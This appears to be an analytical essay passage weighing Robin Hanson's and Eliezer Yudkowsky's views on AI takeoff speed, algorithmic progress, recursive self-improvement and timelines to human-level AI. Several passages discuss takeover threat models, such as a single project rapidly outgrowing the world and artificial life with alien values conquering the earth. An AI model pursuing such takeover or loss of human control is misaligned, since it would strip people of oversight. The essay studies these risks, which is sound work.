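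The closest thing to Hanson's test is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much less computing power a language model needs to reach the same performance with a newer method. The researchers changed one component at a time in a small model and found that most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two.

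They then compared two architectures at several sizes. The older, the LSTM, processes text one piece at a time, and the newer, the Transformer, underlies today's language models. The Transformer's advantage was about 8 times at a low level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77 times with the computing power typical of 2017 and 352 times with that of 2023.

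The gains multiply, so the researchers compared them by their logarithms. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023, of which the Transformer contributed 352 and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7. The share of these two changes is

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%.

The researchers concluded that algorithmic progress looks "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest. The large figures depend on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to models many times larger. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the key assumption by 25% either way.

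On Hanson's test, then, the answer is much nearer to a factor of 100 than to 10%. Yet no team suddenly got 100 times ahead. The Transformer's inventors at Google published it in 2017, so everybody could use it, and most of its advantage appeared only as companies spent more on computing power. The invention was a jump, but its effects arrived gradually and many companies shared them. This is roughly what Hanson would expect, except that this outcome depended on a decision to publish. If a company had kept the Transformer secret, its lead would have grown with every larger model it trained. Rivals might not have seen the danger, since such innovations can look modest at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

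Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, used these results to argue against the idea that AI needs a long series of small algorithmic improvements. He estimated that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning method had saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. He took this as some evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do. If so, a completely new approach to AI could become very powerful soon after its discovery, without thousands of person-years of refinement. Byrnes said he was not remotely an expert and did not consider the comparison strong evidence.

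His own figures also show how much depends on other things. Training the language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by 2026 a model as good cost $73 to train. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware and 8 from better data, with no single factor dominating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Collecting and filtering data is much closer to the patient work Hanson describes than to a sudden insight.

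### Who predicted better

The LessWrong reviewer picked out predictions from the debate and asked whose followers would have been more surprised by each outcome. The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead. The last column below adds what later evidence suggests.

| Question | Reviewer's verdict | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Could a huge database of facts entered by hand lead to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | No change |
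| Will AI come before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, who said yes, by a little | Stronger for Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Stronger for Hanson, because small models now learn from the outputs of larger ones |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Hanson, who said yes | No change |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Less clear-cut, because the biggest algorithmic gains appear only with a lot of computing power |
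| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Unclear, perhaps Hanson, who said yes | Somewhat stronger for Hanson, because of the role of data |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Hanson, who said no, on one reading | Better for Yudkowsky, because of the Transformer |

Hanson came out ahead mainly on the question of computing power. The reviewer noted that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and that this growth was nearly always essential to their better performance. It would have astonished anyone who had believed that a desktop computer was enough.

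Some readers disagreed with the verdicts. One thought Yudkowsky was right about sharing, arguing that language models cannot read each other's internal representations and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch. Byrnes's 2026 account weakens this objection. He thinks the cost of running models of a given quality is falling mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. Distillation spreads abilities from one system to another, though not through the direct exchange of thoughts that Yudkowsky doubted. A second reader thought Yudkowsky had clearly been right about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson about computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

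Yudkowsky thinks he did better than Hanson in their debate. In 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman level at Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's, because DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge and the program had improved. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could advance quickly without such knowledge.

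Yudkowsky later made a similar claim about the language model GPT-3, saying that its architecture was simpler and it generalised more widely than even he had argued it should, so that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". The reviewer searched the text of the debate but couldn't find the prediction Yudkowsky remembered.

Yudkowsky has a good point about generality, even if he did not predict it clearly. Hanson had expected many specific tools, but one fairly simple architecture now does a great many jobs. However, that architecture learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which is where Hanson thought most of the value lay. Each was right about part of the system, but we can't infer much from that about whether FOOM will happen.

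### AI's growing part in AI research

The reviewer did not score whether AI would come to improve AI, which was the centre of Yudkowsky's argument. In 2022 Hanson could still say that the leading systems did basically no self-improvement, but that is no longer true. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%.

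More code does not necessarily mean faster research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when better AI would speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In their model this happens when

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, *e* is how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and *c* is how strongly AI responds to more efficient algorithms. They set *r* to about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set *c* to 6.5, so *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

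They used reports of how much faster engineers work with AI to estimate that the true figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. AI makes research faster, but each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress would slow if people stopped adding researchers and chips. They called this a rough calculation and found that the feedback was getting stronger.

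Feedback of this kind matters for Hanson's argument because it can remove the warning without any large jump. If the first of the 100 discoveries takes two years and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, the whole series takes about 40 years instead of 200. The first 50 discoveries take 37 years, the other 50 take less than three, and the last ten take about two months. Each discovery is still a small step, but someone who waited until half of them had been made would have less than three years left.

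A real speed-up might not last long. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may be good at improving some parts of AI development and not others, in which case progress would spurt and then stall. Computing power could also be a limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. By one estimate, final training runs took only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. A shortage of data could be another limit, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would slow the acceleration without stopping it. A speed-up also doesn't require one system to pull away from all the others. If several companies speed up together, the result is closer to Hanson's collective growth than to a brain in a basement, though people might have just as little time to respond.

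In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a podcast interview with Hanania from before most of this evidence existed, Hanson put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1%. He argued mainly that the scenario requires several unlikely things at once. One obscure project would have to outgrow the whole world before anybody could react, and its priorities would have to change radically as it grew.

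Hanson compared AI with firms, which are more capable than any individual and can improve themselves, but only slowly. Investors already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, so he saw no reason to expect one project to find a vastly better opportunity that everyone else had missed.

The comparison is persuasive against an obscure project in a basement, but less so against a large AI company that already has the money, chips and staff, and whose product can do a growing part of the company's research. Hanson's figure also leaves out slower ways of losing control. He told Hanania that he expected artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, and that its values would probably be very different from ours.

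## The estimate that human-level AI was a century or more away

Hanson could recommend waiting because he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. The figure comes from his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, in which he looked back over 20 years of AI, a field he had worked in from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then NASA. He had just attended a conference on probability in AI, where the most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences true and 8% as describing an important event. Hanson thought this was impressive for such a hard problem, and that the field was making steady progress but had a long way to go.

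### Asking researchers how far they had come

Hanson asked how much of the distance to human-level abilities a subfield had covered in 20 years, counting from where it stood at the start. His own guess for the areas he knew best was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with 20 years' experience roughly agreed. If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps to that pace, the number of years left is

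20/*f* − 20.

An answer of 10% therefore implies another 180 years, and an answer of 5% implies another 380. Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries".

Over the next five years he asked other researchers he met the same question and added their answers to the post. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which search for solutions that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level 20 years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge their subfield as it was conceived 20 years before, since otherwise they could redefine it around whatever had worked.

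That was a sensible precaution, but the sample was poor. In a report on forecasting surveys, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving used "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of participants not selected by an objective criterion.

The method also assumes that each subfield progresses independently. In 2017 Thore Husfeldt said that work on explanations people can understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance to human level, which by this method leaves almost 4,000 years. Within six years, millions of people were asking chatbots to explain things to them. Those chatbots came from general progress in language models, which no one could have predicted by extrapolating from that subfield alone.

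There was already evidence against the assumption of a constant pace before the 2019 interview. The last three people in Hanson's post who commented on the pace, in 2015 and 2016, all reported acceleration within the previous two to five years. Hanson told AI Impacts that past experience is a good guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar, and the acceleration his own respondents reported was a sign that something had changed.

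The estimate depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance to human level in 20 years. At a constant pace, it would need another 180 years. If its pace doubles every decade, it covered about 3% in the first decade and 7% in the second, and will cover about 13%, 27% and 53% in the next three, reaching human level in about 30 years.

### The same question with a larger sample

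AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) tested Hanson's method better. The group had asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and it extrapolated their answers the same way as those Hanson had collected.

| Who answered | Number of answers | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People Hanson asked | about 15 | 372 |
| All respondents to the 2016 survey | 107 | 36 |
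| At least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Hanson had suggested that the difference might arise because he asked only people with 20 years' experience. That explains part of it, and the veterans in the larger survey do support his "at least a century", though there are only eight of them.

Veterans may give longer estimates because they have a better sense of the obstacles, as Hanson thought, or because most of the progress is recent, so their 20-year average includes many slow years. In the example of a pace that doubles every decade, a researcher who joined 20 years ago would extrapolate to 180 years, and one who joined 10 years ago would extrapolate to 135. Both would describe past progress accurately but greatly overestimate the time remaining. Since 67% of the 2016 respondents said progress was accelerating, this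 second explanation deserves at least as much weight as Hanson's.

### Why Hanson distrusted direct answers

Bergal pointed out that Hanson's estimate was longer than those of many AI researchers, and wondered whether people say 50 years about almost any technology. Hanson agreed that researchers tend to say 40 or 50 years when asked directly, but he didn't think anyone should believe these estimates, because they change with the wording of the question. In one survey, a question about when most people would lose their jobs drew dates about twice as far away as a question about when computers would be able to do almost everything. Hanson thought the two dates should be nearly the same, because employers will use computers once computers are cheaper.

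Hanson explained the inconsistency with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When people think about something abstract and far away, they trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details. For example, they are confident of a happy lifelong marriage but unsure whether their current relationship will go well next week. A researcher who has struggled with the same problems for 20 years knows what remains unsolved, so Hanson trusted such a researcher's account of past progress more than a guess about AI in general.

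If the answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but not necessarily the shorter one. The two questions may also have different correct answers. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on AI and jobs, distinguishes between what models can do, the products built on them, early adoption and the reorganisation of work, and argues that the last stage takes decades. If so, a researcher could expect capable computers long before mass unemployment without contradiction.

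AI Impacts' comparison is a stronger objection to Hanson's estimate. In the 2016 survey, the median answer to the direct question was 2056, and extrapolating from the same researchers' reports of past progress also gave 2056. Hanson's method of asking about past progress made no difference in that survey, so his much later date came mostly from whom he asked.

Researchers also sometimes expect too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the order of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Its AI agents had found the solution. This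 was the kind of abstract question about a distant event on which Hanson expected overconfidence, and the researchers were far too pessimistic about AI.

### Earlier booms

Hanson had personal reasons to distrust excitement about AI. In the early 1980s he read about remarkable new programs, believed AI was about to transform the economy, and left graduate school for Silicon Valley. He told AI Impacts that there had been earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and that in each one people had pointed to machines doing things they could not do before. In the 1960s, some thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. He said experienced researchers look at a success like AlphaGo and list the assumptions that made the problem easier.

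In a later podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Hanson described a boom roughly every 30 years since the 1910s. He suggested that if people have made the same kind of prediction five times and been wrong each time, the chance that they are right this time may be no more than one in five. He added that a one-in-five chance could still be worth attention.

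This is a good reason not to take an impressive demonstration as proof that human-level AI is near, but it is weak evidence for another century of waiting, because a technology that eventually works will also have a record of failed predictions behind it. Each boom also began with better methods and far more computing power than the one before, so the booms can't be treated as repeated trials with the same odds. Even a chance well below one in five is much too high to be confident that almost everyone can wait.

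### Cockroaches and computing power

Bergal raised a rival outside view, which forecasts AI progress from the expected growth of computing power and an estimate of how much a given set of abilities needs. Such forecasts often give earlier dates. Hanson replied that hardware was not enough, because computers had long since passed the computing power of a cockroach, and more recently that of a mouse, yet no machine could do everything that either animal does.

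Hanson acknowledged that machine learning offered a way around this. With much more computing power than a brain, a general learning algorithm might find the right software by searching for it. Whether this works depends on how simple the software is and how close present methods are to finding it. He thought evolution had accumulated special-purpose code for rare situations over a long time, and that no easy learning algorithm would reproduce it.

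Long mentioned that Christiano suspected AI was already near insect-level abilities, and that AI Impacts was thinking of testing this on tasks that bees perform. Hanson wanted a tougher test. He said a machine that did the bee dance would be "cute", but "it's not doing the bee". The artificial insect would have to survive in a complicated world with predators and parasites, though he would accept a simulation.

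The cockroach example shows that computing power alone doesn't produce abilities. But the forecasters Bergal described need only assume that software follows once there is enough computing power and people work on it, and few people have had a reason to spend billions on an artificial cockroach. An AI could do most office work and research without being able to move like a cockroach. Hanson's comparison is stronger for physical work. In 2014 the roboticist Aaron Dollar told him that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way in 20 years, though with noticeable acceleration. If human-level AI has to do nearly everything people do, including work with their hands, robotics could delay it until well after AI has taken over much of the thinking.

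### When nobody knows the distance

Byrnes's more basic objection in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* was that nobody knew how many important insights were missing, how quickly they would come, or how long it would take to write and debug the code. Prominent experts disagreed about the steps, and none of them had built a human-level AI. Byrnes would defend "nobody knows when AGI is coming", but thought nobody could justify saying it would definitely not come within 20 years. He acknowledged that Hanson had not quite said this.

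Hanson's confidence in small steps doesn't answer the objection. Suppose that human-level AI takes 100 small steps. Someone gives a 90% chance that the average total wait is 200 years and a 10% chance that it is 15. If it is 200, AI almost certainly won't arrive within 20 years. If it is 15, the typical variation is only a year and a half, so AI almost certainly will. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10%.

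This is about the same as the 9.5% chance in Hanson's example of a single unpredictable discovery, where he accepted that people should prepare early. Modest doubt about the distance to human-level AI therefore cancels all of the reduction in risk that came from assuming progress in small steps.

Small steps still have the advantage of giving some warning. After three years, 20 of the 100 steps would be complete if the average wait is 15 years, but only one or two if it is 200. Anyone able to count steps could then tell which case they were in, and in the 15-year case they would have about 12 years left. That is not enough time to build a field that takes 15 years, but it is much better than no warning.

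Hanson answered that "we can roughly guess that we're not almost there", because experienced researchers uniformly said so. They were right that human-level AI was not five years away in 2019. But to wait safely, people needed to know that it was not 15 or 20 years away either, and Hanson had little evidence for that beyond his informal survey.

### Tracking automation through jobs

Hanson proposed tracking, among other things, how automated American jobs are. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports from O*NET, a US database of occupations, on the automation of 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019. They tested which of 251 job features predicted the automation ratings. The best 25 features together explained about 55% of the variation, while pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained only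 about 15%.

The best predictors fitted traditional kinds of automation and did not change over the 20 years. Increases in automation predicted no change in pay or employment. In the post *Automation*, Hanson said he looked at such data because most revolutions grow out of earlier trends. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, he conceded that the data might miss a rise in the overall level of automation, since people may judge whether a job is "highly automated" by the standards of their time.

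The data are good evidence that AI had not transformed American work by 2019. An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly found little sign of a general acceleration in job losses among the occupations people most often cite as threatened. But the job ratings are updated far too slowly to serve as a warning system. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) explains that O*NET gets new information on only about 100 occupations a year and carries over the old ratings for about 800. A change that affected every job at once would take around nine years to show up fully.

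Faster measures now exist, though each has a weakness. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the general approach of predicting automation from benchmarks fundamentally flawed, though it praises the care that went into GDPval's tasks. Anthropic has charted how much of its own research and development AI has automated over time, which is closer to what Hanson had in mind. The chart covers only one company, but AI research is the job whose automation most affects how soon other jobs are automated.

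Hanson has also used the share of income that AI earns as a gauge, and said that this share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Todd. This is still less than 0.1% of a world economy of over $100 trillion a year. But such a gauge can look reassuring until quite late, because if a share of 0.1% tripled every year, it would reach 24% in five years.

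### The estimate in 2026

Human-level AI in the full sense had not arrived by December 2026, but the date alone does not refute Hanson's estimate of a century or more. His rate of progress is easier to check. Between 2012 and 2026, a typical subfield advancing 5–10% every 20 years would have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance to human-level ability. This is very hard to reconcile with what happened in mathematics and programming. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

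Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Following Hanson's advice to discount the enthusiasts would have made a forecaster's predictions of AI progress worse in this period. Cautious forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by 2026, and there were none.

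In the most dramatic recent forecast, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both milestones leave out physical work, so neither is quite human-level AI as Hanson discussed it.

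Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

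Hanson would have reason to be wary of this. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and forecasts that move so much on one report could move back. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how scepticism about early dates grew in 2025, before many experts turned sharply the other way in early 2026. Still, the forecast rests on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research, which is much closer to the concrete evidence Hanson wanted than an impressive demonstration would be.

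Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world, or of at least doubling scientific progress, was 2038, though he could not rule it out within nine months. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compared superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always 20 years away. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a little under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. It also predicts that AI will complete software tasks that would take people years, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. The gap between these two forecasts suggests that people still have an advantage in work that is hard to check or needs original thinking.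 Hanson's point about simplifying assumptions, which applied to Go, still holds in this form, but for a much smaller part of intellectual work.

Hanson's most recent clear estimate seems to be in Blaze Media's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* The piece is undated, but its examples, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, suggest it was written in 2022 or 2023. He gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI, with wide uncertainty, but was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years" and was happy to bet on it. Estimates from him in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether he still believes this.

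He said there that his early mistake had taught him that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". This is a good lesson, but it applies to long distances as much as short ones. Someone who takes it seriously should spread their probabilities widely, which is hard to do while being pretty sure about the next 30 years.
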